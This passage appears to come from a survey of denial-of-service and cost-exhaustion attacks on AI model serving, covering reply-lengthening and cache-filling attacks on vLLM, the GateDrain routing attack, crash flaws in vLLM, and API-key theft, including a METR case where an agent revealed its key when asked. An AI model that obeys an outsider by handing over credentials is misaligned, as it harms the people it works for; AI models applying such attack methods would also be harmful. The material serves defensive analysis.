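Ni and colleagues also built the attack inputs with full access to the model they overloaded. When they moved JPPO inputs between open models, only half of the slowdown remained on average. The same loss on Qwen2.5-VL would reduce A from 5.2 to about 3.1 and raise the overload point at 80% utilization from 4.6% to about 7.4% of traffic.

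Each card in the experiment finished one reply before starting the next. This is the most important difference from large providers, which normally use continuous batching. Wang and colleagues point out that with continuous batching, short requests do not have to wait for long ones to finish.

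## What batching and shared memory change for other users

A long reply can delay other users even when the server runs several requests at once. In the simplest form of batching, the server starts a group of requests together and admits no others until the whole group has finished. Suppose four captions run to 20, 50, 80 and 1,000 tokens, and each decoding step takes 40 milliseconds. The three short captions finish within 3.2 seconds, but new requests can't take their places until the long one finishes at 40 seconds.

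Continuous batching avoids this by letting the group change after every step. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which each step generates one token for every running request, and the server replaces finished requests with waiting ones before the next step. In the example, the first place becomes free after 0.8 seconds, and a waiting request can take it at the next step. The long caption still holds its own place for 40 seconds while the other three places serve short requests one after another.

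### How little a single long reply delays others

Wang and colleagues measured this protection with vLLM, the open-source serving software that Kwon and colleagues introduced. They ran Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on one NVIDIA L40S accelerator with a batch size of 16. The hostile requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. When 50% to 75% of requests were hostile, normal users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%. Their time per output token rose by about 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

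They also derive a limit on the harm. With B places in the batch, one hostile request raises the average time to first token of a normal request by at most its own prefill time divided by B:

E[TTFT with attack] − E[TTFT without attack] ≤ T_prefill / B,

where E means the average and TTFT is the time to first token. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the hostile reply does not appear in the formula at all.

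The bound holds only if the server has spare memory and its utilization is below 1 − 1/B, where B is the number of places in the batch. The long reply occupies one place, so the remaining places must be able to carry everyone else's requests. With 16 places, utilization must stay below 93.75%.

Length matters again once the attacker sends a steady stream. The average number of places the attacker holds is

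hostile requests per second × seconds per reply.

At 40 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token reply holds a place in the batch for 40 seconds. If the batch has 16 places, 12 such requests a minute fill 8 of them on average, and 24 a minute fill all of them. Replies half as long would fill half as many. Wu, Zhong and colleagues, who built the FastServe serving system, explain that short requests can wait behind long ones even under ordinary traffic, because existing servers run each request until it finishes.

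The slower output has a different cause. Each decoding step reads the KV caches of all running requests, so more stored text makes the step slower for everyone. Wang and colleagues model the time per step as

a × (tokens in the cache) / (memory bandwidth) + b,

where a is the number of bytes stored per token and b covers work that does not depend on the cache. When they profiled the accelerator, the part of the computation that reads the cache slowed as the cache filled, while the other parts they examined took about as long as before.

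This slowdown is limited too. After loading Qwen3-8B, an L40S has room for about 25 gigabytes of KV cache, or some 170,000 tokens. It reads about 864 gigabytes per second, so even a full cache would add only about 29 milliseconds to each step. Normal users in the main experiments waited about 35 milliseconds per token without an attack. Doubling that would be noticeable, but the text would still arrive faster than most people can read. The long delays begin when the server runs out of cache memory.

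### What happens when the cache is full

Kwon and colleagues report that OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters, needs 800 kilobytes of cache per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a request at its maximum of 2,048 tokens. On an accelerator with 40 gigabytes of memory, the model's weights take up about 65%, and close to 30% is left for the cache, which is enough for only about seven requests of maximum length.

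Earlier serving systems reserved space for the longest possible reply as soon as they admitted a request. Most replies ended far sooner, and only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual tokens. vLLM divides the memory into small blocks and allocates them as replies grow. Kwon and colleagues found that this let a server handle two to four times as many requests at the same latency.

Because most replies end well before their maximum length, the server accepts more requests than it could hold if they all ran long. *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management* (2025) explains that this lets the server run many more requests at once, with only rare evictions. An attacker can make evictions frequent by causing enough replies to run long.

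New requests are delayed first. vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival, and if the first in line needs more memory blocks than are free, the rest must wait too. Suppose the cache has room for 1,000 more tokens, and the next request contains a photo of 1,296 tokens. Ten text questions of 50 tokens each would all fit, but if they are behind the photo, none can start until enough memory is free for it. Wang and colleagues call this head-of-line blocking. It can happen even when the processor has spare capacity.

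Running requests also need more memory with each token they generate. When no memory block is free, vLLM typically evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the waiting line. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains that the server recomputes an evicted request once memory becomes available. The server must then process the original input and the partial reply again. The user sees the reply stop partway through and resume later. vLLM also logs a warning, so an operator who reads the logs can notice the problem.

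Some servers copy the evicted cache to ordinary computer memory instead. *Stream2LLM* (2026) compares the time to recompute a request's cache with twice the time to copy it, because the cache has to be copied out and back. For Qwen3-8B, the cache of a 4,000-token request is about 590 megabytes. At 32 gigabytes per second, the nominal speed of the connection in the test server, copying it takes about 18 milliseconds each way.

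Recomputation can take much more computation for long requests, since part of the work grows with the square of the length. One extra token can trigger an eviction that forces the server to process thousands of tokens again. Wang and colleagues base their proposed attack on this imbalance.

### Filling the cache deliberately

The Fill and Squeeze attack first fills the cache with long replies so that new requests cannot start. It then keeps memory use close to the limit, which forces the server to repeatedly evict and recompute requests. The attacker needs no special access to the server and can use ordinary written prompts.

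The main tests used vLLM 0.11.2 with default scheduling on a single L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory. Normal users sent short instructions at random intervals. Wang and colleagues compared Fill and Squeeze with three earlier attacks that only try to lengthen replies. Engorgio uses prompts optimized to keep the model from stopping, LoopLLM causes repetition, and ExtendAttack gives a reasoning model many small decoding tasks. The table shows normal users' average time to first token over five runs, with the attacker's token cost per run in brackets.

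| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s ($1.18) | 0.13 s ($0.83) | 0.10 s ($1.17) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s ($0.80) | 3.46 s ($0.71) | 1.07 s ($1.06) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 13.29 s ($0.85) |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 5.31 s ($0.95) |
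| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s ($0.42) | 104.50 s ($0.46) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

With plain text, the average time to first token rose about 75-fold on Qwen3-8B, to 11 seconds, and more than 700-fold on Gemma3-12B, to 98 seconds. The P99 on Qwen3-8B was 400 seconds, but given the average, at most about 3% of requests can have waited that long, and many of the others may have started normally. On Gemma3-12B the P99 was 168 seconds, so a large share of users must have had long waits for the average to reach 98.

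Replies also arrived more slowly once they had begun. Average time per output token rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds on Qwen3-8B and from 68 to 244 on Gemma3-12B. Reading a full cache would explain only a small part of the increase on Qwen3-8B. Evictions probably explain most of the rest, because stopping for a minute greatly raises a reply's average time per token.

The attack cost less than a dollar per run on every model in the table. The paper's summary puts the saving over earlier attacks at 30% to 40%, but the results varied more than that. Compared with ExtendAttack alone, combining it with Fill and Squeeze cost 54% less on Qwen3-8B but slightly more on the DeepSeek model.

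Much of the harm on Qwen3-8B depended on keeping memory near its limit. In a separate test, the full attack raised the average wait to 12.1 seconds. A version that only requested long replies, without adjusting to the server's state, raised it to 3.6 seconds, which is still about 24 times the normal wait.

### Are longer replies harmless on their own?

Wang and colleagues' main results do not support their broad claim that earlier attacks on reply length are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems. LoopLLM multiplied the average wait by 12 on Qwen3-8B and by 27 on Gemma3-12B. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack multiplied it by about 166, more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain text, and cost 10 cents less.

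Averages can also hide severe delays for a few users. With LoopLLM on the DeepSeek model, the average wait was 1.07 seconds, although the P99 was 0.56 seconds. If both figures are right, the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

Engorgio was the only attack with almost no effect, and it may have failed to produce long replies. On Qwen3-8B, each Engorgio request cost the attacker about a tenth as much as a LoopLLM request, and output tokens normally make up most of the cost of such attacks. The three earlier attacks ranked in the same order by cost per request as by delay on all three models. This suggests that longer replies did delay other users when they were long and numerous enough.

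The eviction counts also support this. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM caused 3,414 evictions per run and ExtendAttack caused 3,179, compared with 1,367 for Fill and Squeeze with plain text. The two earlier attacks evidently filled the memory many times without trying to control it.

The small effect in the first experiment is still credible, because the server was under much less strain. If the batch size of 16 was the limit on simultaneous requests, each request would have needed more than 10,000 tokens to fill the cache. In the main tests, the cache did fill, and the bound on added delay no longer applied.

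Results on SGLang, another widely used serving system, weaken the general claim further. LoopLLM raised the average wait on Gemma3-12B to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze, and even Engorgio raised it to 201. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SGLang reserving room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits each request. With a 170,000-token cache, about 41 reservations would use up the budget, even if most of the physical memory were empty. Reserving space can reduce later evictions, but it makes new requests start waiting sooner.

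*ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that long replies alone caused server failures. A server running an 8-billion-parameter model on four older consumer graphics cards received 10 hostile text prompts a minute, and each took about four minutes to process. About 40 requests would therefore run at once. This fits the measured latency, which grew more slowly after the fortieth prompt, when early replies began to finish. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

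However, that server was very weak. It slowed considerably even when output was capped at 256 tokens, which limited the hostile requests to about 43 tokens a second in total. It also ran on the Transformers library, which people mainly use to run models rather than to serve many customers.

A second, more convincing experiment in *ThinkTrap* used a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B accelerators with 64 gigabytes each, again with 10 hostile prompts a minute. The serving software, MindIE, handled requests in order of arrival. The service collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a detector that stopped repetitive replies.

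### Servers on which the attack failed

Fill and Squeeze depends on several features of the default vLLM setup. All customers share one cache, the server does not skip a large request to admit a smaller one, and no customer has a memory quota. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that quotas and fair scheduling would weaken the attack.

The attack also failed on Llama-3.1-8B. The average time to first token was 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it, although time per output token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. The attacker spent $3.73, several times as much as on the other models. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to end replies early. Llama 3.1 supports contexts of about 128,000 tokens, so the lower maximum was presumably a setting on their server.

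When Wang and colleagues spread a model over four accelerators instead of two, the delay fell sharply, and with eight the same attack no longer worked. One reason is that the accelerators split a single copy of the weights, which leaves more room for the cache. For Qwen3-8B, eight L40S cards could cache roughly 2.2 million tokens, about 13 times as many as one card.

A larger attack might still work against the eight-card server, because the attack's strength stayed fixed while the server grew. If the cost rose in proportion to the cache, a run that cost $0.75 on one card would cost about $10 on eight. The actual cost could be higher, since a faster server finishes replies and frees memory sooner. Even so, money would be a minor obstacle compared with the limits providers place on each account.

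It is less certain how close real services come to filling their memory. Wang and colleagues observed a production service running a model based on Qwen3-235B on two servers with eight accelerators each. Its cache use peaked at 62.6%. They did not attack the service, so this shows only that an attacker would have had to fill at least the remaining 37% or so. In a separate laboratory test that imitated real traffic, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, when ordinary requests already occupied much of the cache.

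All of these attacks used text. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single machine and did not test models spread across several machines. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a large provider's image service would respond.

### Reconciling the two serving experiments

Ni and colleagues found that JPPO requests making up 5% of traffic could overload four graphics cards, while Wang and colleagues found almost no delay when 50% or more of requests were hostile. The difference comes largely from how many requests each server could run at once and how much spare capacity it had.

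In the test by Ni and colleagues on MS-COCO photos, the attacker sent an average of 2.19 JPPO requests a minute to Qwen2.5-VL. Each took about 24 seconds, so the attacker occupied

2.19 × 24 / 60 = 0.88 places

on average. The pool had only four places, one per card. The attack therefore took up 22% of a pool that had only 20% to spare. If continuous batching had given each card 16 places at the same speed, the attack would have taken up only 1.4% of the 64 places. The actual share would be somewhat higher, since each step is slower when a card handles more requests.

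*ReasoningBomb* makes the even stricter assumption that each request occupies all eight accelerators in its simulated server. Its results therefore describe a server that handles one request at a time, though hostile requests could also account for a large share of the work on a batched server.

An operator would normally fill the extra places. If batching let the same cards serve ten times as many customers, and normal traffic grew until the cards were again 80% busy, the attacker would need about ten times as many requests to overload them, or around 20 a minute, which is still close to 5% of traffic.

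Batching reduces delays below the overload point, because extra places in a batch help as extra machines in a shared pool would. Past that point, the queue grows under either method. The isolation bound does not cover overload, which Ni and colleagues deliberately created.

When Wang and colleagues tested different shares of attack requests, they held the total request rate constant, so hostile requests replaced normal ones. Ni and colleagues added attacks to traffic that already kept the cards 80% busy. An attack share of 50% in the first setup can strain a server less than 5% in the second if the first server started with much more spare capacity.

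### Testing verbose images on a batched server

Neither experiment shows what altered images would do to a server with continuous batching. Ni and colleagues left production scheduling to future work. They also shrank the photos to 224×224 pixels, about 64 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, and capped replies at 512 tokens, so their results are a poor guide to memory pressure. Even with a 200-word prompt, a JPPO request would hold fewer than 1,000 tokens in the cache.

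Larger photos would change the calculation. A request's demand on the cache depends on how much memory it occupies and for how long. If it has I input tokens and writes O output tokens at a steady speed, its total demand over time is approximately proportional to

I × O + O² / 2.

The first term counts the input, which stays in memory until the reply ends, and the second counts the growing reply. The table shows how the demand changes when a reply grows from 100 to 1,024 tokens.

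| Input | Demand with a 100-token reply | Demand with a 1,024-token reply | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text question, 50 tokens | 10,000 | 575,000 | 58× |
| Photo, 1,296 tokens | 135,000 | 1,850,000 | 14× |

A longer reply increases the demand of a text request by a far larger factor than that of a photo request, because a photo already takes up a lot of memory. But the demand of a normal photo request is 13 times that of a normal text request, so a server that handles many photos may have less free memory before an attack starts.

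A useful experiment would add attack requests to a fixed stream of normal photo requests at several levels of server utilization. It would record the number of requests completed and the normal users' time to first token and time per output token, including P99 values. Average reply length alone would not show whether the attack delayed other users.

The researchers would also have to record how many places were in use, how full the cache was and how often the server evicted requests. Otherwise they could not tell whether delays came from a shortage of places, a shortage of memory or slower memory reads. Each run would have to continue until delays stopped rising or it was clear that the server could not keep up.

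The comparison would need unaltered photos sent at the same rate, as well as text requests for long answers. The photos should be a realistic size, because a large image takes longer to process before the reply begins. vLLM can divide that work into smaller pieces and continue generating other replies between them, but the image's tokens still occupy the cache.

Finally, the test should include reply lengths that attackers have achieved on commercial services. For a 1,296-token photo and a normal 300-token reply, JPPO's typical 7% increase in reply length on Gemini would raise demand on the cache by about 8%, while ChronoPatch's 81.5% increase on ChatGPT-5 would nearly double it.

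## Other images and videos that raise serving costs

A request can be expensive to serve even if the reply is short. Before a vision-language model generates a reply, the server prepares the image, runs it through an image encoder (a separate neural network that turns pixels into tokens) and processes the tokens in prefill. An attacker can increase all of this work by sending an ordinary, unaltered large photo or long video.

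### Resolution, image count and video length

Under Anthropic's formula, an image of 896×896 pixels uses 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. For the same image, *ModServe* (Qiu, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) lists higher counts for three open models, with 1,280 tokens for InternVL-2.5, 6,404 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 7,290 for LLaVA-OneVision. These models cut an image into tiles and produce a fixed number of tokens per tile, so a higher resolution generally means more tiles and more tokens.

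Qiu and colleagues also studied a week of traffic to multimodal models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The median image was about 500 by 500 pixels, or 324 tokens by Anthropic's count. A square image reaches the newer Claude models' limit of 4,784 tokens at about 1,930 pixels a side. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, uploading the larger image instead of the median one adds 1.8 cents to the developer's bill. A verbose image that lengthened a caption from 100 tokens to a 1,024-token cap would add the same amount but take a good deal of preparation.

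Phone photos usually exceed the ceiling, so a developer who forwards them at full size usually pays the maximum per photo, and an attacker can't raise that charge with a bigger one. Shrinking uploads before forwarding them would lower both the normal bill and the possible loss from an attack.

The charge also grows with the number of images. Ten images at the per-image token limit use 47,840 tokens, which cost 19 cents on Opus 5.5. Models usually process a video as a series of still frames, so its cost depends on how many frames the service takes from it. At 324 tokens per frame, 32 frames use 10,368 tokens whether the video lasts a minute or an hour. A service that takes one frame per second would get 600 frames from a ten-minute video, or 194,400 tokens.

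In *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, Papaioannou and Doudali (2026) measured requests one at a time on several open models. Text requests occupied roughly 10 to 10,000 tokens of cache, images 1,000 to 10,000, and videos 10,000 to 100,000 or more. The time to first token was typically 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for text, under a second for images, and 1 to 10 seconds for videos. An ordinary video can therefore occupy a server for as long as a hundred short questions.

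Token counts are a poor guide to the encoder's share of the work. InternVL-2.5 produces relatively few tokens, but Qiu and colleagues found that its 6-billion-parameter encoder took ten times as long as LLaVA-OneVision's, which has 400 million parameters. Encoding made up 79% of the time to first token on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, 54% on NVLM-D and 25% on InternVL-2.5. In the production traffic that *ServeGen* (2025) describes, half of the image requests spent 75% of their time to first token downloading, preparing and encoding images before prefill began. However, Papaioannou and Doudali found that encoding took a negligible share for LLaVA-72B and Qwen3.5-27B.

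Batching also helps less with encoding than with decoding, because a single image already keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units almost fully busy. Qiu and colleagues found that encoding time rose in proportion to the number of images in a batch, so a batch of ten images takes about ten times as long as a single image.

### Text requests behind images and videos

A short text question can wait behind another user's video. Papaioannou and Doudali tested this with LLaVA-72B on four accelerators, using a mix of 40% short text, 30% long text, 20% image and 10% video requests. When the server handled only text, the P99 time to first token was 0.53 seconds. In the mixed load, text requests had a P99 of 3.7 seconds and an average of 1.96 seconds, even with a scheduler the researchers designed to protect them.

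Long text prompts also delay short ones, so images and videos may not explain the whole increase. But when Papaioannou and Doudali raised the share of images and videos in a separate test on one accelerator, text requests waited longer, particularly at high request rates.

Their scheduler estimates each request's prefill time and memory use, gives the lightest requests priority, and raises the priority of other requests the longer they wait. Image requests started 3 to 10 seconds sooner than under standard vLLM, while videos started about 1.5 to 3 seconds later. An attacker who uploaded long videos would therefore mostly delay other people's videos. The scheduler offers less protection against a large number of light requests, because it would admit them first.

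Users who send images can delay each other too. *ServeGen* notes that a request with few image tokens may have to wait at the encoder behind requests with many.

### Running the encoder on separate accelerators

An operator can also put the encoder and the language model on different accelerators. Qiu and colleagues' ModServe does this, and text-only requests skip the encoders. On 128 accelerators with traffic modelled on the Azure data, this separation alone reduced the P99 time to first token by 42% for Llama 3.2 Vision and 47% for InternVL-2.5, compared with vLLM. These figures cover all requests, so they don't show the gain for text-only requests.

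On a small server, the same arrangement can make text users wait longer. Papaioannou and Doudali gave two of their four accelerators to the encoder and two to the language model. With LLaVA-72B, text requests waited more than 25 seconds for a first token, because the language model had lost half of its hardware to an encoder that was mostly idle. Across the models they tested, 60% to 80% of the total capacity was idle.

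Separation did reduce latency by up to 35% with InternVL3.5-38B, whose encoder is much slower. The two studies are therefore compatible, though Papaioannou and Doudali had to build their own version of ModServe because its code is not public. *A Matter of Stages* (2026) likewise concludes that the benefit depends on the model, the workload and how the operator divides the hardware, because moving data between stages adds overhead.

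A fixed division also suits only one mix of traffic. Qiu and colleagues found that an existing method for predicting language-model traffic was wrong by 79% on average when they applied it to image requests. ModServe can reassign accelerators, but only every five minutes, so a short burst could be over before it responds. *ElasticMM* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) moves accelerators between text and image requests as the load changes. On eight accelerators, it cut the time to first token to as little as a quarter of vLLM's.

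A separate encoder can still become overloaded. *EAServe* (2026) reports a test in which images arrived faster than one system's encoder could process them. The queue grew throughout the run, and every request had to wait behind the backlog. An attacker who flooded a separate encoder would therefore mainly delay other people who send images, and text users would notice only if many of those images reached prefill at once. However, all of these experiments used ordinary traffic rather than a deliberate attack.

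### Images that trigger a larger model

Some services run a small model on the user's device and send only uncertain cases to a larger model in the cloud. *GateDrain* describes an attack that alters images to make the small model uncertain. The request is no larger than before, but the service does more work to answer it.

The tested system sorts pictures into 100 categories. The device compares the probabilities of its two best guesses and sends the picture to the cloud if they differ by less than 0.72. The attacker calculates pixel changes that narrow this gap, within the same limit that most verbose-image studies use. On 1,000 test pictures, the attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, multiplying cloud demand by 2.16. Pixel changes within an eighth of that limit would have been enough for the attack.

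This result requires full access to the model on the device, but weaker attackers also did well:

| What the attacker has | Share sent to the cloud | Cloud demand |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the device's model | 99.9% | 2.16× |
| Only the ability to see whether the cloud answered, with up to 31 tries per picture | 88.5% | 1.91× |
| One prepared alteration, reused on every picture | 78.75% | 1.72× |
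| A similar model on which to prepare each picture | 69.4% | 1.50× |

An attacker needs to alter a picture only if they have to use that particular one. Nearly half of the unaltered pictures already went to the cloud, so if the attacker chose eight at random, at least one would go there about 99% of the time.

Cloud demand cannot rise much beyond 2.16 times its normal level, because 46% of pictures already go to the cloud without an attack and each picture goes there at most once. If the small model normally handled 90% of pictures, the same attack could multiply cloud demand by ten. A more capable small model saves the operator more money, which also means an attack can undo more savings.

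The delay figures come from a simulation of one cloud accelerator, based on measured processing times. The service received 50 requests a second, half of them from attackers. The attack raised the number of requests reaching the cloud from about 23 a second to 36.5, the most the accelerator could handle. Normal users' P99 delay for cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46.

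This tenfold increase depends on how close the accelerator already was to its limit. At 40 requests a second instead of 50, the delay grew by a factor of 2.66, and at 30 by a factor of 1.60. When all users sent requests at the same regular moments, the factor was 2.26, mainly because delays were already long before the attack. The simulation processed one picture at a time and could not add machines, and an attacker who controls half the traffic is already powerful. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how the attack works than for predicting delays at a typical service.

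*GateDrain* does not analyse bills, but its attackers are ordinary users who have not logged in, so the operator would pay for the added cloud work, either through its own hardware or a provider's invoice. In the main case, total cloud requests rise from 23 to 36.5 a second, so an operator that paid per request would owe 59% more. Other users would wait longer but pay nothing extra. A device's owner could be charged if the cloud service billed each device and a planted image reached the device's camera, but *GateDrain* does not test whether the alteration survives being photographed.

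A captioning service could use the same design with two vision-language models. Suppose it tries Claude Haiku 5.5 first and passes 10% of photos on to Opus 5.5. At the prices given earlier, 1,000 captions would cost about $0.90. If every photo went on to Opus, they would cost $7.36, about eight times as much, even if the replies were no longer. *GateDrain* tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could alter photos to make a captioning service pass them on.

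### Inputs that crash the server

Mistakes in serving software can let a single request stop a server completely. Several published advisories describe such flaws in vLLM.

By default, vLLM takes at most 32 frames from a video, but one of the ways it loads video enforced no limit. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755*, a single request could make the server unpack so many frames that it ran out of memory and crashed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists versions from 0.7.0 up to but not including 0.19.0 as affected. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so operators needed to upgrade.

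*CVE-2026-5497* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) appears to describe the same flaw but lists the affected versions as 0.8.0 and later. An operator who relied on that entry alone might not realise that version 0.19.0 fixed the problem.

Another flaw involved embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from an image. Some servers let users submit these directly, which saves encoding the image again. vLLM checked how many dimensions an embedding had but not the size of each one, and embeddings of the wrong size crashed the engine. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*, the flaw dates from version 0.5.5. Version 0.11.1 fixed it. Operators who could not upgrade could restrict access to trusted users or turn off all inputs except text.

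Text alone could trigger a third flaw, so blocking suspicious images would not have prevented it. Multimodal software uses special tokens to mark an image's place in the prompt. vLLM could treat ordinary text as these tokens, look for image data that did not exist and crash. The security tracker for NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, lists the affected vLLM versions as 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0, which fixed the flaw.

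Some flaws affect only one family of models. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) describes an image whose unusual dimensions caused an error in vLLM's code for Idefics3 models and shut down the whole server. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw at 6.5 out of 10. The flaw exposes no data but has a high impact on availability.

A crash interrupts every request on the server, including text-only ones. It doesn't directly add to anyone's token bill, but applications that retry failed requests may pay for some of the work twice. Companies that run vLLM themselves can install the fixes, while developers who buy tokens have to rely on the provider to do so.

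### Comparison with verbose images

These methods differ most in how much preparation the attacker needs and how easily an operator can stop them.

| Method | Access needed | Largest measured effect | Whether a patch or size limit ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose image | A copy of the model or many trial requests | Replies 122 times as long on an open model with a 1,024-token cap, but only 1.8 times on a commercial service | An output cap limits the loss |
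| Large image or long video | Permission to upload it | Time to first token of 1 to 10 seconds for a video, against under a second for an image | A limit on pixels, images and frames prevents the excess |
| Image that triggers a larger model | A copy of the small model for the full effect | 2.16 times the cloud demand and 10.46 times the P99 delay | No, because the image is valid and of normal size |
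| Malformed input | Permission to send requests to an unpatched server | Complete shutdown | A patch ends it |

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering an expensive stage from limits on its results. An output cap limits the cost of a verbose image because it stops the decoding. It doesn't reduce the cost of encoding a long video, because the server encodes the frames before the reply begins. A frame limit works only if the server applies it before unpacking the video and on every path by which a video can arrive.

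GateDrain is harder to stop by inspecting or cleaning the image. Strong JPEG compression only reduced the share of pictures sent to the cloud to 85.6%, and attackers who prepared for the compression raised it back to at least 99.8%. The operator can instead limit how many requests the cloud accepts from each user.

For most attackers, a large upload is the simplest of these methods. On an application that accepts video, it may well cost the operator more than any verbose image has on a commercial service. Verbose images have an advantage only where the operator already limits upload size and keeps its software up to date. Strict size limits also affect legitimate users. A dog is recognisable in a 500-pixel photo, but the small print on a receipt may not be readable at that size, so a receipt scanner has to accept larger and more expensive images.

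## Large bills from stolen keys and open applications

The best-documented cases of cost exhaustion outside the laboratory involve stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that an application sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Security companies call this theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) it targets.

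Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, covers incidents that the company's security business, Mandiant, handled that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to the report's figures, quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organizations before the attackers lost access.

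*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. The attacker was supplying keys to Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys.

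Customers on an unlimited plan have no reason to limit their use, and here the victim pays the metered bill for it. The thieves would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to bring in $1 million, so they probably earned far less than the victim lost.

These are the large cases that Google chose to publish. Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google did not report the number of incidents or victims or the total loss, so the figures are not averages. They do match a 2024 warning in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, which put the potential cost to a victim at over $100,000 a day with the most advanced models of the time.

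### From an exposed credential to a resold model

Most of the attackers in Google's cases got in with a cloud credential, such as an active login session or a key that software uses to identify itself. David (2026) notes in *LLMjacking* that several victims had never switched on an AI service. The attackers activated services such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API themselves and ran up the bill within minutes or hours, so a company can owe a great deal for AI without having built anything that uses it.

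Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 attack, based on a case study by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker held a long-term key to a cloud account but could not reach the AI models at first. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, gave the account more permissions and completed the provider's requirements for model access, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second.

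Other thieves look for model keys directly. One group in Google's report collected them from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request for a single token of output. These requests cost almost nothing, and the victim's security tools did not detect them. An alarm triggered only by high spending would also miss this stage of the theft.

The people who steal access are often not the ones who sell it. Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers", while Unit 42, a research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them transfer stations. The resellers pool many keys, switch between them and charge customers for use. In cases Unit 42 responded to, attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, which led to nearly $1 million in charges. Neither company names its victims, so Google's and Unit 42's cases may overlap.

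### Three weeks of use at METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to the account METR (2026) published on 31 August.

A METR researcher had set up a web application for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server. An AI tool had written the application, which was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned off that check and left the site open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker then got the key by asking an agent on the server to reveal it, and set up a way to log in again later.

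The thief used the key for three weeks. METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its researchers often run very large tests, and they were used to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal usage dashboard did not show all users how many requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so nobody noticed the usage on an invoice. It had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

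The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not owe the $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the sum as commercial value rather than a direct financial loss. The developer bore the cost of the computing, which was probably well below the list price. METR still had to investigate with its security consultant, replace its credentials and wipe the researcher's laptop.

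A paying customer would have owed about $28,600 a day on average for the same use. An invoice of that size might have exposed the theft sooner, but only if someone looked at it before the end of the month.

### Small developers and refunds

A three-person team in Mexico normally paid about $180 a month for AI services. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the team's compromised Google key to run up $82,314.44 in charges, according to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that the team tried to negotiate but said Google had not offered to reduce the charge.

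Much of the money was spent on Gemini 3 Pro Image, which generates pictures, so those charges are not evidence that anyone used verbose images.

TokenLedger's *I lost $48,000 to a leaked API key* (2026) is a founder's account of a similar loss. A Google Cloud key ended up in a public GitHub repository in October 2025. About 48 hours later, the founder opened the billing page for an unrelated reason and found a $48,000 charge. The account had $25,000 in startup credits, which left about $23,000 to pay, and the total was still rising. The founder started TokenLedger in response, and so has a commercial interest in the story.

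The smallest of these losses appears in a post on Google's developer forum, *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*. The developer had put a personal key into a web application as a fallback for users who had not supplied their own. The software that packaged the application copied the key into the code sent to every visitor's browser, where anyone could read it. The developer, who suspects that an automated scanner found the key, asked Google for a refund.

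| Victim | Amount | Cause | Duration | Average per hour | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Google's report | Nearly $1 million | Stolen keys that supplied Jet Night | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 | Billed to the company |
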